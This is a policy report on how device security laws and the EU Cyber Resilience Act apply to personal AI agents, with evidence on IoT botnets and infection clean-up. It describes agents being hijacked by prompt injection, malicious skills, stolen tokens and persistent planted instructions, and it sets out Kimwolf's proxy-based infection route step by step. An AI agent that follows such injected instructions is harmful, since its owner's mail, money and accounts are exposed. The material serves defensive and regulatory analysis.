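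Companies that build on OpenClaw could indirectly improve the free version. A company that sold a packaged agent in the EU would have to check that OpenClaw's code did not make that agent insecure. If it found a flaw in the code, it would have to tell OpenClaw's maintainers and share any fix it had developed.

It is less clear whether the Act covers an agent on a rented server. The Commission reads the Act as covering software that users download, install or otherwise receive to run on their own side, and as generally excluding software that runs remotely and that users only access. A hosting company might install OpenClaw for a monthly fee and give the customer full control of it. The customer then operates the program without downloading it, so the arrangement has features of both categories.

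It is also unclear whether skills count as software. The Act defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code", while a skill may be a page of ordinary English. An agent would follow either, but a court might not treat the page as code. Even if it did, the Act would usually not cover the people who write skills, because most skills are free.

### A vendor-hosted agent

Muse and Dots run on their providers' servers, so the five device laws do not cover them as standalone services. The UK's and Australia's rules can apply to software outside a device, such as a security camera's phone app, but only because the software belongs to a device the rules cover.

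Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers an agent may depend on how people access it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance includes browser extensions and apps that users install, but excludes web applications that people reach only through a browser, unless they support a product that the Act covers. Nannini and colleagues similarly conclude that a purely web-based agent may fall outside the Act.

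When an installed app relies on the provider's servers, though, the Act can treat what happens on them as part of the product. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* sets out the guidance's three conditions for this. Dots would probably meet all of them if a user can direct a dot from ChatGPT's phone app:

1. The processing happens at a distance. Each dot has its own computer in OpenAI's cloud.
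2. The product could not perform one of its functions without it. The app could still answer questions, but it could not run a dot.
3. The manufacturer designed the software or had it designed. OpenAI built Dots.

On this reading, the Act would cover a dot for a customer who uses the app but not for one who uses only a browser. This odd boundary may matter little in practice. If both customers' agents run on the same system, OpenAI would have to secure that system for the app user, and the browser user would benefit too.

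If a start-up's app instead sends requests to a model that another company designed and runs, the model would probably fail the third condition and so would not count as part of the start-up's product under the Act. The start-up would still be responsible for the app and for any servers it had programmed itself.

Even for Dots, the Act would not cover everything an attacker might target. It does not require manufacturers to manage risks to their company networks as a whole, and according to Orrick, the Commission does not count internal systems, such as the infrastructure for distributing security updates, as part of the product. Manufacturers must still deliver updates securely, but an intruder in those internal systems could change every agent at once. The EU leaves the security of those systems mainly to the NIS2 Directive, which covers medium-sized and large cloud service providers.

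Lawyers have disagreed about how far the Act reaches into online services. DIGITALEUROPE, an association of technology companies, noted in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025) that the Act's introductory paragraphs seem to exclude cloud services, but the wording of its rules could include them. The law firm BCLP says the Act's broad definition of software extends it to "numerous digital services".

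The Commission's guidance interprets the Act more narrowly than BCLP does, and national authorities are likely to follow it. But the guidance is not binding, and a court could read the Act differently. Noerr's *EU Commission sets out details of the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that many of the Act's terms are open to interpretation. It is also unclear when donations make an open-source project commercial. The Act's introduction lists donations that exceed a project's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity, while the guidance says that a simple donation link does not count as commercial activity, even if the project receives more than it spends.

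The reporting duties already apply, so providers cannot wait until 2027 to take a position on whether the Act covers their agents. Dots became available in the European Economic Area in December 2026. If the Act covers them through the app, OpenAI must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. Flaws that researchers find before any attacker uses them, such as the two reported in Muse, do not trigger this duty.

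### An agent built into a device

The laws apply most clearly to a device such as a smart speaker that can read its owner's email and order groceries. California's law would require reasonable security. The UK and Australia would apply their three duties, and Australia's government lists home assistants among the products it meant to cover. The EU's radio-equipment rules would apply if the speaker had Wi-Fi, as nearly all do. Whether Japan's rules applied would depend on whether the speaker connected directly to a telecoms network or through a home router.

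Whether these laws apply can depend on the form of the device. If a company put the same agent in a small desktop computer, the product could fall under the UK's and Australia's exemptions for computers, although the agent could do just as much damage.

| Law | Self-hosted, free and open-source | Vendor-hosted | Built into a smart speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | No | Only with a direct connection |
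| UK | No | No | Yes |
| EU radio-equipment rules | No | No | Yes, with Wi-Fi |
| Australia | No | No | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Usually outside, or lighter duties for a steward | Probably, if it has an installed app | Yes |

Even if these laws cover an agent, they may do little to protect it from hijacking. The speaker might have no password, and then the UK's and Australia's password rules would have no effect. Australia's definition of a password also excludes cryptographic keys and API keys. That exclusion probably covers the tokens that give access to the owner's mailbox, so the rule would not stop a manufacturer from storing them insecurely. A speaker that met all three duties could still follow an instruction hidden in an email.

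The Cyber Resilience Act requires more. The speaker's manufacturer would have to protect stored data, limit the ways an attacker could get in and reduce the damage from a successful attack. The Act also lists "smart home general purpose virtual assistants" among its riskier products, so the speaker would face the same assessment rules as a router or security camera.

That stricter treatment depends on a product's core function. A television with the same agent would still have to meet the Act's security requirements, but the built-in assistant alone would not put it in the riskier class. An installed agent like OpenClaw would be harder to classify if a company sold it and advertised its ability to control lights and door locks. The company could call it a general office assistant, while a regulator might consider it a smart-home assistant even though it has no speaker.

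### Is susceptibility to prompt injection a "vulnerability"?

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. An agent's susceptibility to prompt injection, meaning its tendency to follow planted instructions, seems to fit this definition. The Act also requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where the product's risk assessment makes that requirement applicable. Every agent developer knows about prompt injection, but none has eliminated it. Read strictly, these two provisions could keep every personal agent that the Act covers off the European market.

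Regulators are unlikely to go that far. According to Orrick's summary, some risk can remain if the manufacturer has dealt with it sufficiently; otherwise, the product may need different functions. A provider might therefore be able to sell an agent that sometimes follows injected instructions, if it must ask its owner before sending money. An agent that could empty a bank account without asking would be harder to defend.

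Manufacturers have little detailed guidance on where that line falls. As of April 2026, none of the planned product-specific standards was for AI agents, according to Nannini and colleagues. The general standards cover topics such as secure defaults and access control, but not prompt injection. The group drafting the browser standard had agreed to exclude browsers with agent functions. Nannini and colleagues explain that the technology is changing quickly and there is not yet enough experience to standardise it.

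Most of the general standards are due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the Act fully applies. An agent's manufacturer will have to design its product before then, so it will have to decide for itself what "secure by default" means, for example whether the agent may run commands without asking.

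## Did IoT security laws reduce compromise rates?

Nobody seems to have shown that IoT security laws reduced compromise rates. The largest botnets grew after the first laws took effect, and by March 2026 four of them together had about five times as many devices as Mirai had at its peak. But these botnets relied heavily on weaknesses that the laws' main requirements did not address, so their growth does not prove that the laws had no effect.

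### What would answer the question

A convincing study would count infections per device before and after a law took effect, for products the law covers and products it doesn't. It would make the same comparison in a country without such a law.

Suppose the number of infected cameras per 10,000 falls from 40 to 28 in Britain after the law, and from 40 to 34 in a similar country without one. Britain's number would probably have fallen by six anyway, and the law might explain the other six. But if infections of exempt products also fell by six more in Britain than in the other country, the cause is probably something that affects both covered and exempt products, such as internet providers cleaning up infected home networks.

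No study of this kind is well known for California, Japan or the UK, and one would be hard to carry out. Researchers would need to know what each infected device is and when it was sold. Antonakakis and colleagues could identify the manufacturer in only about a third of their Mirai scan records. Manufacturers also start to comply before a deadline, so the "before" period already includes some of the law's benefit. If they sell the improved model everywhere, the comparison country benefits too, and a law that reduced compromises worldwide could appear to have had no effect.

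### Did products change?

The most direct evidence comes from the months before the UK law took effect on 29 April 2024. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), surveyed 33 manufacturers and checked the public information of 70.

| Duty | Survey: already met for all products | Survey: very or quite likely to be met by the deadline | Check of 70 companies |
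|---|---|---|---|
| No shared or guessable passwords | 52% | 85% | 46% complied at least partly |
| A public contact for reporting flaws | 58% | 85% | 33% showed evidence of complying |
| A published update period | 27% | 88% | Unclear for 49% |

The researchers had identified 394 manufacturers, so fewer than one in ten took part. Some refused because they feared the consequences of admitting that they did not comply, which suggests that the 33 were better prepared than the rest. Even if the sample were random, 17 companies out of 33 would be consistent with a true share of about 35% to 67%. Six of the 33 considered the password duty irrelevant to them, perhaps because their products have no passwords. Among the other 27, 63% already met it for all their products.

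Manufacturers told the researchers that most of the duties were easy to meet, but that the update period was hard to state because their products depend on long supply chains. The survey ended as the law took effect, so it can't show whether they kept their promises.

Later product tests suggest that shared default passwords are now uncommon. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026) examined six consumer devices and found no shared password in any of them. The one camera, a Tapo C210, has a local account that stays off until the owner creates a password. The paper also cites an earlier study of 270 devices, which found manufacturer's documentation for 170. That documentation listed a default password for eight devices (4.7% of the 170), and the practice was most common among smart TVs.

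Six devices are too few to represent the market, and none of them was a television. Reviews of documentation can also miss hidden second passwords, like those in some of Mirai's targets, because manuals don't list them. The 100 devices without documentation may have come from less careful manufacturers. Neither set of results compares products from before and after a law, so they can't show how much of the improvement is due to legislation.

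Enforcement in Britain seems to have been light. IASME, a company that certifies connected devices, wrote in *One Year On* (2025) that the regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, had encouraged businesses to seek guidance rather than immediately using its powers against them. Reports of fines or recalls under the law are hard to find. IASME also wrote that manufacturers' statements of compliance had "varying degrees of reliability". IASME gains customers if buyers distrust those statements, but the criticism is plausible because nobody outside the manufacturer has to test a product before it goes on sale.

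California's law had been in force for six years when Krebs on Security (2026) described cheap Android TV boxes that third-party sellers offered through Amazon, Best Buy, Newegg and Walmart. Nearly all the boxes that one researcher tested accepted commands without a password from anyone on the same network. Such a box seems unlikely to meet California's requirement of "reasonable" security, yet Californians could apparently order one as easily as anyone else.

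A law can also shift insecure products to other countries instead of improving them. Manufacturers in the DSIT study expected to scrap or recycle stock that did not comply, or sell it outside the UK. Attackers could still use the devices sold abroad against British websites.

### Did infections change?

Two long-running projects collect data that could help show whether IoT security laws reduced compromise rates. Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology runs NICTER, which monitors unused internet addresses for scanning traffic, much as Antonakakis and colleagues did for Mirai. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit, scans the internet for exposed services and passes on reports of infected machines. Data from both can help show whether password-guessing malware is becoming more or less active in a country, and Shadowserver's scans can show how many devices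 still leave Telnet open.

Neither series can separate the effect of a law from other changes at the same time. When Japan's rules took effect in April 2020, its NOTICE programme was already warning owners of vulnerable devices. If Japanese infections fell after that date, the cause could be the rules, the warnings or people replacing old routers.

Changes in the malware can make such counts misleading. Kimwolf is a botnet made up mostly of Android TV boxes. Unit 42 examined a February 2026 version and found that its developers had removed all the code for scanning, exploiting flaws and guessing passwords. Separate programs now infect new devices. A TV box running this version would send no probes to NICTER's unused addresses, so a count based on scanning would miss it. If the box were behind a home router, Shadowserver's scans would probably not reach it either. Both series could therefore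 improve while the number of infected homes went up.

Counting addresses causes the opposite error. According to Krebs on Security, the Chinese security company XLab saw 2.7 million addresses connected with Kimwolf but warned that they did not represent 2.7 million devices, and put the number of devices at 1.8 million or more. A count at any one moment would be too low, because the TV boxes are spread over many time zones and owners switch them off at night.

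Attack traffic by country is an even weaker substitute for compromise rates. Cloudflare (2026), a company that protects websites against DDoS attacks, reported that Brazil overtook the United States as the largest source of attacks in the first half of 2026, with 14.9% of the traffic against 13.4%. A country's share can fall even when its number of infected devices doesn't. If American devices send 15 of every 100 units of traffic worldwide, and Brazilian devices then add another 20, the American share drops from 15% to 12.5%.

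### Did botnets shrink?

The biggest ones grew. The table gives the most recent sizes that researchers or authorities have published.

| Botnet | Reported size | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai | 600,000 devices | November 2016 |
| Aisuru | 1–4 million (estimate) | Third quarter of 2025 |
| Kimwolf | About 2 million | January 2026 |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad together | More than 3 million | March 2026 |
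| Dysphoria | 200,000 | July 2026 |
| FlyLegit | About 2,015, in mainland China only | September 2026 |

*Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, by Yoachimik and Pacheco, gives the wide-ranging Aisuru estimate. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets* (2026) gives the combined figure. If Kimwolf still had 2 million devices in March 2026, the other three botnets would have had little more than a million between them, so the upper end of the Aisuru estimate looks too high for that date.

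Botnets can be hard to tell apart. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* calls Kimwolf the Android variant of Aisuru, and Unit 42 believes that the same operators run both. Krebs on Security concluded from XLab's research that different groups seem to run the two, and that journalists and researchers, including Krebs, had probably blamed Aisuru for some of Kimwolf's early attacks. Some estimates may therefore count the same devices twice.

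BadBox 2.0 is missing from the table because its current size is unclear. The name covers a vast number of Android TV box models that come with malware already installed and no real security, according to a later Krebs on Security article (2026). Kimwolf's operators may also have gained direct access to BadBox 2.0 (Krebs on Security, 2026).

Attacks have grown more than botnets have. In November 2025, an attack linked to Aisuru and Kimwolf peaked at 31.4 terabits per second (Paganini, 2026, *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare*). The attack lasted only 35 seconds, but its peak was about 32 times the combined peak of the 2016 attacks on OVH. According to Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*, the number of DDoS attacks more than doubled in 2025, and the largest kind grew by 700%.

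These records are a poor measure of how many devices were infected, because each device can now send more traffic. An earlier Aisuru attack reached 29.7 terabits per second. If the botnet had between 1 and 4 million devices and all of them took part, each sent between 7 and 30 megabits per second, compared with about 7 in the OVH attack. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) reports that Aisuru had captured rented cloud machines as well as cameras, routers and firewalls. The higher figure would not be surprising, because a cloud machine usually has a much faster connection than a home camera.

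The number of large attacks is also a poor guide to compromise rates, because it can rise even after police act against botnets. On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany seized domains and servers that operators used to control the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. Cloudflare blocked 130 attacks of more than a terabit per second in the first quarter, nearly all of them before the operation, and 805 in the second quarter.

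Part of the explanation is that attackers turned to reflection. They send small requests to public servers and forge the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. This lets attackers cause a large flood with a few machines, without infecting the servers.

These large attacks fell to 251 in the third quarter. Cloudflare (2026) said the police operation was a possible reason, but the total was still almost twice that of the first quarter. Attacks of all sizes reached 18.2 million, about three times as many as a year earlier, and new botnets such as Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot had appeared. A researcher who used attack counts to judge a security law could reach opposite conclusions depending on the quarter they chose.

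### How attackers recruit devices now

Kimwolf reached 2 million devices without needing factory passwords. Benjamin Brundage, the founder of the security company Synthient, worked out how, and Krebs on Security published the findings in January 2026. An infection takes five steps:

1. A phone or TV box in someone's home runs a residential proxy program, which lets paying strangers send their traffic through the household's connection. Such programs often come hidden inside games and other apps.
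2. The attacker pays a proxy company for access to that connection.
3. The company is supposed to refuse requests for private addresses such as 192.168.0.1, which belong to devices inside the home. The attacker gets around this by requesting a website name that has been set to point to a private address.
4. The request reaches a TV box or digital photo frame on the same home network. The manufacturer has left on Android Debug Bridge, a tool for testing devices in the factory, and it accepts commands without a password.
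5. The attacker sends a command that installs the malware.

The home router's firewall doesn't help, because the attacker's request comes through a device that is already on the home network. That device might belong to a visitor. If a friend stays for the weekend and uses the Wi-Fi on a phone with a proxy program, an attacker could use the phone to infect the host's photo frame, which could stay infected after the friend leaves.

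One popular TV box, the Superbox, accepts debug commands only from programs on the box itself. This would normally be safe, but the box also runs a proxy program, so a stranger's commands can appear to come from inside it. A reverse proxy could defeat OpenClaw's loopback setting in much the same way.

Brundage saw Kimwolf use this route to recover from almost nothing to 2 million infected systems in a couple of days, after a takedown had cut off its control servers. Mirai took almost four months to reach 600,000. But Brundage only saw Kimwolf use one proxy network, IPIDEA, which fixed the flaw in December 2025 after he reported it. The TV boxes still accept commands without a password, so attackers could use them again if they found another way into the home network. According to the Justice Department, JackSkid's operators also targeted devices behind firewalls.

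Other botnets exploit old software flaws. A Fortinet analysis in ASCII.jp's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026) lists ten flaws that attackers used to spread Evooo1Bot, which reuses Mirai's attack code. Seven of the ten became known in 2022 or earlier, and the oldest dates from 2007. Antipov's *Уязвимости с 2013 года и алгоритм RC4* (2026) reports that Dysphoria's operators have controlled 200,000 devices for years, partly by exploiting flaws from as early as 2013. Devices that received security updates for as long as people used them would have resisted many of these attacks.

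Some botnets, including Evooo1Bot, still guess passwords. IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026) describes another that looks for weak Telnet passwords, as Mirai did. FlyLegit also uses a router flaw from 2018 and, unlike Mirai, survives a restart. Researchers counted about 2,015 active FlyLegit bots in mainland China over six days in September 2026. The worldwide total is presumably higher, but nothing suggests it approaches Mirai's.

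| Way in | Example | Would a ban on shared default passwords stop it? | What would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing passwords | FlyLegit | Yes, unless the owner chose a weak password | Limits on repeated guesses as well |
| Known software flaws | Evooo1Bot, Dysphoria | No | Security updates that reach the device |
| Open debug access | Kimwolf | No, because there is no password | Switching off services that owners don't need |
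| Malware installed before sale | BadBox 2.0 | No | Checks on products before people can buy them |

Neither UK nor Australian law required unused services to be switched off, so a TV box with open debug access could still comply with the password rule as long as any passwords it had were unique.

### Why any effect would come late

Even if every manufacturer obeyed a security law, the devices in people's homes would change slowly. By December 2026, the UK's law had been in force for about 2.6 years. Suppose, for illustration, that devices last eight years, that people buy them at a steady rate, and that 70% of new ones comply. Then about 23% of the devices in use would be compliant ones bought since the law took effect.

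- Share of UK devices sold since the law began: 2.6 / 8 = 32.5%
- Share of UK devices that comply because they are new: 32.5% × 70% = about 23%
- Share of the world's devices, if the UK has 3% of them: 23% × 3% = about 0.7%

If devices last only five years, as the Australian Government estimates, the UK figure rises to about 36%, but the global figure is still only about 1%. Mirai's successors infect devices all over the world, so a change of that size would make no visible difference to them.

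The law's own effect is smaller than 23%, because some manufacturers would have used unique passwords anyway. About half of the companies in DSIT's survey already did so for all their products before the deadline. If half of all new devices would have complied without the law, it improved only another 20% of them, or 6.5% of the devices in use. If password guessing also caused half of all infections, the law would have reduced infections in the UK by about 3%. A 3% change is too small to detect in any of the data described above.

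The security writer Bruce Schneier is more optimistic. He argues in *The UK Bans Default Passwords* (Schneier on Security) that a ban like this benefits people everywhere, because manufacturers won't make a separate version of a device for each country. In the example, if the UK's law causes a third of new devices sold in other countries to comply, about 11% of the world's devices would comply because of it after 2.6 years. That is roughly 15 times the share if the law affected only UK sales. The expected sales of non-compliant stock outside the UK would reduce this effect at first, but they should end once the old stock runs out.

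### Have the laws failed, or have attackers moved on?

Botnets are larger than in 2016, and the Justice Department counted hundreds of thousands of infected devices in the United States alone. Enforcement seems weak, and insecure TV boxes remain easy to buy. These facts count against the laws, but they don't show what would have happened without them. The world now has many more connected devices, and if most of them still had a password from Mirai's list, botnets might be larger still. Kimwolf is also weak evidence against a password rule, because its operators didn't need passwords.

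The argument that it is too early to tell is convincing for the UK and even more so for Australia, whose rules took effect in March 2026. It is much weaker for California and Japan, whose rules date from 2020. Assuming, as before, an eight-year device life and 70% compliance, about 60% of the devices there should now comply. If the laws had greatly reduced infections, the drop should be easiest to see there. But 70% may be far too high for both, because California requires no proof of compliance and Japan's rules cover only devices that connect directly to a telecoms network.

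The evidence best fits a third explanation, that breaking in through default or weak passwords has become harder and attackers have used other methods. Default passwords seem to be uncommon in new products, the one recent botnet that relies heavily on weak Telnet passwords looks small, and the largest ones grew in other ways. But the evidence doesn't show that the laws caused this change. Rival Mirai groups began exploiting software flaws in November 2016, more than three years before any of these laws took effect.

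Closing off one route can still be worthwhile if the others are harder or more expensive for attackers to use, but that doesn't seem to have been the case here. The flaws that Evooo1Bot used to spread were already public, and anyone can rent access to a proxy network. A password rule for personal agents could have the same limited effect, since attackers can already get in through other routes, such as malicious skills and prompt injection.

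The Cyber Resilience Act will be a better test of such laws, because its main duties go well beyond passwords. Those duties start in December 2027, so if devices last eight years, only a quarter of those in European homes will have been sold under the Act by the end of 2029. Researchers could learn something sooner by comparing infection rates among devices of the same type sold just before and just after the duties start, but only if they begin recording models and sale dates before then.

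## What has been shown to remove infections?

The best evidence is for quarantine, in which an internet provider restricts an infected customer's connection until the customer deals with the problem. In a trial at a Dutch provider, 92% of quarantined customers were free of Mirai after 14 days, compared with 74% of those who received no warning. Warning emails made no measurable difference. Quarantine also works on devices already in people's homes, whereas product rules mostly affect new ones.

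### The quarantine trial

Çetin and colleagues followed 220 of the provider's customers who had Mirai infections. Between June and October 2017, the provider quarantined 97 of them in its usual way, and the researchers only observed what happened. From November 2017 to April 2018, they randomly assigned the other 123 to quarantine, an email or no notice for 14 days.

The provider learned of infections from Shadowserver's daily reports. It then limited each infected customer's connection to 41 websites, which included clean-up tools, webmail, online banking and a forum for elderly people. Customers who tried to visit another site saw a page explaining the infection and how to remove it. They could restore their own connection by filling in a form describing the steps they had taken. After two quarantines within 30 days, they had to ask the provider's staff to restore it.

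To check the results, the researchers monitored decoys and about 300,000 unused internet addresses for probes from the customers' addresses. They counted a customer as clean only if no sign of Mirai reappeared in the 21 days after the 14-day test.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, improved notice (randomised) | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
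| Email only (randomised) | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice (randomised) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine, standard notice (observed only) | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |

Most of the quarantined customers would have ended up clean anyway, so the 92% overstates the effect of quarantine. Compared with no notice, quarantine got about 18 more customers in every 100 clean, though with groups this small the true gain could be anywhere from about 3 to 33. Quarantine also worked faster, with 88% of quarantined customers clean after five days, compared with 60% of those who received no notice.

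Emails are easy to miss. Of the 16 emailed customers who were interviewed, eight remembered receiving the message and six had read it. All 18 interviewed customers from the randomised quarantine group had read their message.

Quarantine worked even though many customers misunderstood the problem. About a third ran a virus scanner on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. But around 40% of quarantined customers disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who only got an email.

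### Why most devices recovered without a notice

Switching a device off removes Mirai, and people switch devices off for many reasons. In the group that received no notice, 37% of infections appeared only once or twice and disappeared within an hour. Some of these may have been storage drives briefly plugged in at a friend's house. Only 58% of the provider's business customers, who seem to restart their equipment less often, recovered without a notice.

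This explains why infections disappeared but not why they did not return, since vulnerable devices in the laboratory were usually reinfected within an hour. The researchers ruled out changes of internet address as a cause, because the provider's records linked each address to a customer. They could not completely rule out that other malware their sensors did not recognise had taken over some of the devices.

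Hijacked agents would probably recover less often than infected IoT devices, because planted instructions like AgentWorm's survive a restart.

### Closing ports and cleaning up

An internet provider can also block the ports that malware uses, so nobody outside can reach a customer's Telnet service. *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* (Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this lowers infections, using data on 342 broadband providers in 83 countries from January 2016 to May 2020.

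The study counted Mirai infections from probes to unused addresses, and used internet scans to see how many of each internet provider's customers had ports open for Telnet, file transfer or remote router management. It then tested whether providers whose customers had closed more of these ports had fewer infections in 2018–2020. The test allowed for each provider's size, its earlier infections and how developed its country's internet was.

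More than three-quarters of the providers had fewer open Telnet and file-transfer ports by the end, but this had no significant effect on Mirai infections. The researchers suggest that newer versions of Mirai had switched to other ports. They also note that infections might have been higher if the closed ports had stayed open.

General malware clean-up seemed to matter more. Providers in the top quarter for reducing malware on ordinary computers had Mirai infection rates 29% lower than those in the bottom quarter. The difference was 48% when providers were ranked by how well they reduced other IoT malware. These gaps are between very different providers, and an extra 10% cut in other IoT infections went with only 1% or 2% fewer Mirai infections.

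These results are correlations. Noroozian and colleagues could not see what each provider had done, so they inferred clean-up efforts from falling infections, but infections could also fall because customers replaced old devices. The Dutch trial makes it more plausible that clean-up helped, because random assignment rules out device replacement as the explanation.

### Japan's NOTICE programme

Japan tries to find devices with weak passwords and warn their owners before attackers reach the devices. The search involves guessing passwords, so the country first changed the law. From November 2018, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) had a legal duty to carry out the search. The duty was meant to last five years, but a second amendment in December 2023 removed the time limit.

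NICT's programme, NOTICE, began in February 2019. It scans participating providers' addresses and tries about 600 username and password pairs on devices that ask for a login. When a pair works, NICT tells the provider, which finds and warns the customer. By December 2023, 82 providers with 112 million addresses had joined, according to *The Achievements of the NOTICE Project over the Past Five Years* (Eto and Kasama, 2025).

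The number of devices with weak passwords on Telnet or SSH, its encrypted successor, fell by 32%, from 2,005 in December 2020 to 1,365 in December 2023. This is weak evidence that the warnings worked, because the count peaked in December 2020, which makes the fall look larger, and there was no comparison group of unwarned owners. But Eto and Kasama note that new devices with weak passwords kept appearing, so owners may have fixed more devices than the drop in the total.

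*IoT 機器調査から見える技術基準適合機器のセキュリティ対応状況* (Eto, 2025) reported that NOTICE was finding 14,667 devices with weak passwords a month by April 2025. The programme had started testing web login pages as well, so the tenfold rise in detections does not show that the problem had grown by as much. Between 83% and 96% of the weak devices were models from 2019 or earlier, before Japan's product rules took effect.

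NOTICE's password scans also count devices with weak passwords rather than infected ones. Kasama and Murakami explain that Mirai closes Telnet after it infects a device, so a device that still answers on Telnet is probably not infected (*Investigation of Abuse Risk of IoT Devices with Weak Password Settings*, 2025).

NICT finds infected devices by looking for the unusual number that Mirai puts in its probes, but much of the newer malware leaves it out. JPCERT/CC's *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response centre, found that only about 30% of the Japanese addresses probing Telnet still showed Mirai's characteristics by March 2026. The others were also compromised, so a search for Mirai alone would miss most of the infected devices.

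The warnings have the same weakness as the Dutch emails. *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか* (Takashima, 2026) describes a user study in which a NOTICE email caught the attention of only 5% of participants. When they read it, 83% thought it was suspicious or spam.

The largest falls came when a company acted for many customers at once:

- In March 2022, NOTICE managed to log in to more than 4,000 identical devices at one provider. They were modems that the provider had supplied, and it had installed corrected software on them by early May.
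- In 2024, a provider serving apartment buildings blocked outside access to a vulnerable router model. The number that NOTICE could see fell from 13,939 in May to 1,295 in June.
- After a Japanese manufacturer released a fix for a home router and NOTICE began sending warnings, the number of devices spreading malware fell from about 6,000 to 2,000.

None of these cases had a control group, but a 90% drop in one month is hard to explain by owners replacing their routers. Blocking outside access did not repair the flaw, though, and malware already inside a home network could still reach the router.

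Eto reports that such declines level off after a while, and compares the remaining devices to snow that stays on the ground all winter.

### Taking away the control servers

A takedown removes the attacker's control over a botnet without repairing its devices. NICT found that RapperBot, malware that mainly infected video recorders, was set to look for its control server at a web address that nobody had registered. In June 2025 NICT registered the address, and about 60,000 infected devices made contact. NICT could identify the manufacturer of about 50,000 of them, and roughly 65% of those were made by TVT.

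RapperBot's control traffic stopped on 7 August 2025, around the time the US Justice Department announced charges against its alleged operator. NICT thinks the charges probably helped to end the botnet, and in its report on 2025 it treats RapperBot's activity as over. But since about May, another botnet, MountBot, had been infecting some of the recorders that RapperBot used to target, so the end of RapperBot did not make them safe.

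Other takedowns had a shorter or less certain effect. Kimwolf recovered within days of losing its control servers, and attack counts do not show whether the March 2026 seizures reduced infections.

### Who could quarantine an agent?

The Dutch provider could detect an infection, contact the owner and cut the connection. Emailing owners without cutting their connections had no measurable effect. In the RapperBot case, the attacker was cut off, but the owners still did not know that their recorders were vulnerable. No single company can do what the Dutch provider could for every kind of personal agent.

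| Company | What it can see | Can it reach the owner? | What it can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent vendor | The agent's actions and what it reads | Yes, through the app | The whole agent |
| Model provider | Requests to its model | Usually, through the account | Access to its model |
| Skill registry | The skills it publishes | Not reliably | New downloads |
| Internet provider or hosting company | Traffic, most of it encrypted | Yes, as its customer | The home connection or rented server |

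The vendor of a hosted agent is in the strongest position to remove an infection. Meta, for example, could stop a Muse agent from acting and show its owner a notice, while still letting the owner read old conversations. This would resemble the Dutch quarantine, which left webmail and banking available. The clean-up would also have to cover the agent's memory and any stolen tokens.

Recognising a hijacked agent would be harder than recognising Mirai, whose probes were easy to identify. A hijacked agent sends emails and makes purchases, as healthy agents do. Suppose attackers control 10,000 of 10 million Muse agents, and Meta has a test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one healthy agent in 1,000. If Meta paused every flagged agent, it would pause 9,000 hijacked agents and almost 10,000 healthy ones.

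Such mistakes would harm people who depend on their agents. In the observed part of the Dutch study, 18 of the 97 quarantined customers complained that they could not work, and five threatened to cancel their contracts. A vendor could limit the disruption by blocking only payments and outgoing messages until the owner had checked the agent.

A model provider has less control over a self-hosted agent. The provider can refuse requests that look malicious, but the agent may be able to switch to another company's model. Refusing requests also does not remove malware from the owner's computer or cancel stolen tokens.

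A skill registry has even less control, because withdrawing a harmful skill leaves the installed copies in place.

If a self-hosted agent runs an open-weight model on the owner's computer, there may be no agent vendor or model provider to step in. There may be no skill registry to do so either, if the owner hasn't installed skills from one. That leaves the internet provider, which could notice a traffic flood, mass scanning or contact with a known control server. It would probably not notice an agent sending private emails to an attacker over an encrypted connection, especially if the attacker used a popular service such as Telegram.

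Restricting the connection would also affect everyone else in the home. A hosting company could be more precise by suspending a single rented server. Most exposed OpenClaw copies run on such servers.

If an attacker copies tokens and uses them from another computer, the service that issued them, such as the owner's email provider, has to stop the attacker, because neither company can.

Internet providers also have little financial reason to help. Çetin and colleagues note that quarantine costs money and can drive customers away, and that only a fraction of providers use it. Sombatruang, Caulfield and colleagues' *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT* (2022) studied 27 Japanese providers and several hundred device owners, and found that neither group treated IoT security as a priority. Staff at the providers struggled to get support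 from their executives, although customers wanted more filtering of malicious traffic and said they would pay for it.

Agent vendors have a stronger incentive, at least when a hijacked agent harms their own customers. But they would still risk losing customers whenever they paused an agent by mistake.

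## What would baseline security rules for agents have to require?

Baseline security rules for agents would have to go well beyond passwords. Attackers and researchers have taken over agents through skills, stolen tokens and hidden instructions, and a unique password would not have stopped them. Of the eleven rules in the table, the first seven adapt existing duties for connected devices, and the last four address problems that devices such as cameras don't have.

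A rule is much easier to enforce if it comes with a test. "Agents must be secure by default" has no test, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether almost any product complies.

| Rule | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A new installation refuses anyone without a login | Install it in every supported way, then try to connect from another machine and through a proxy |
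| Unique secret | Each installation generates its own long random token | Install 1,000 copies and look for repeats; try to set a one-letter password |
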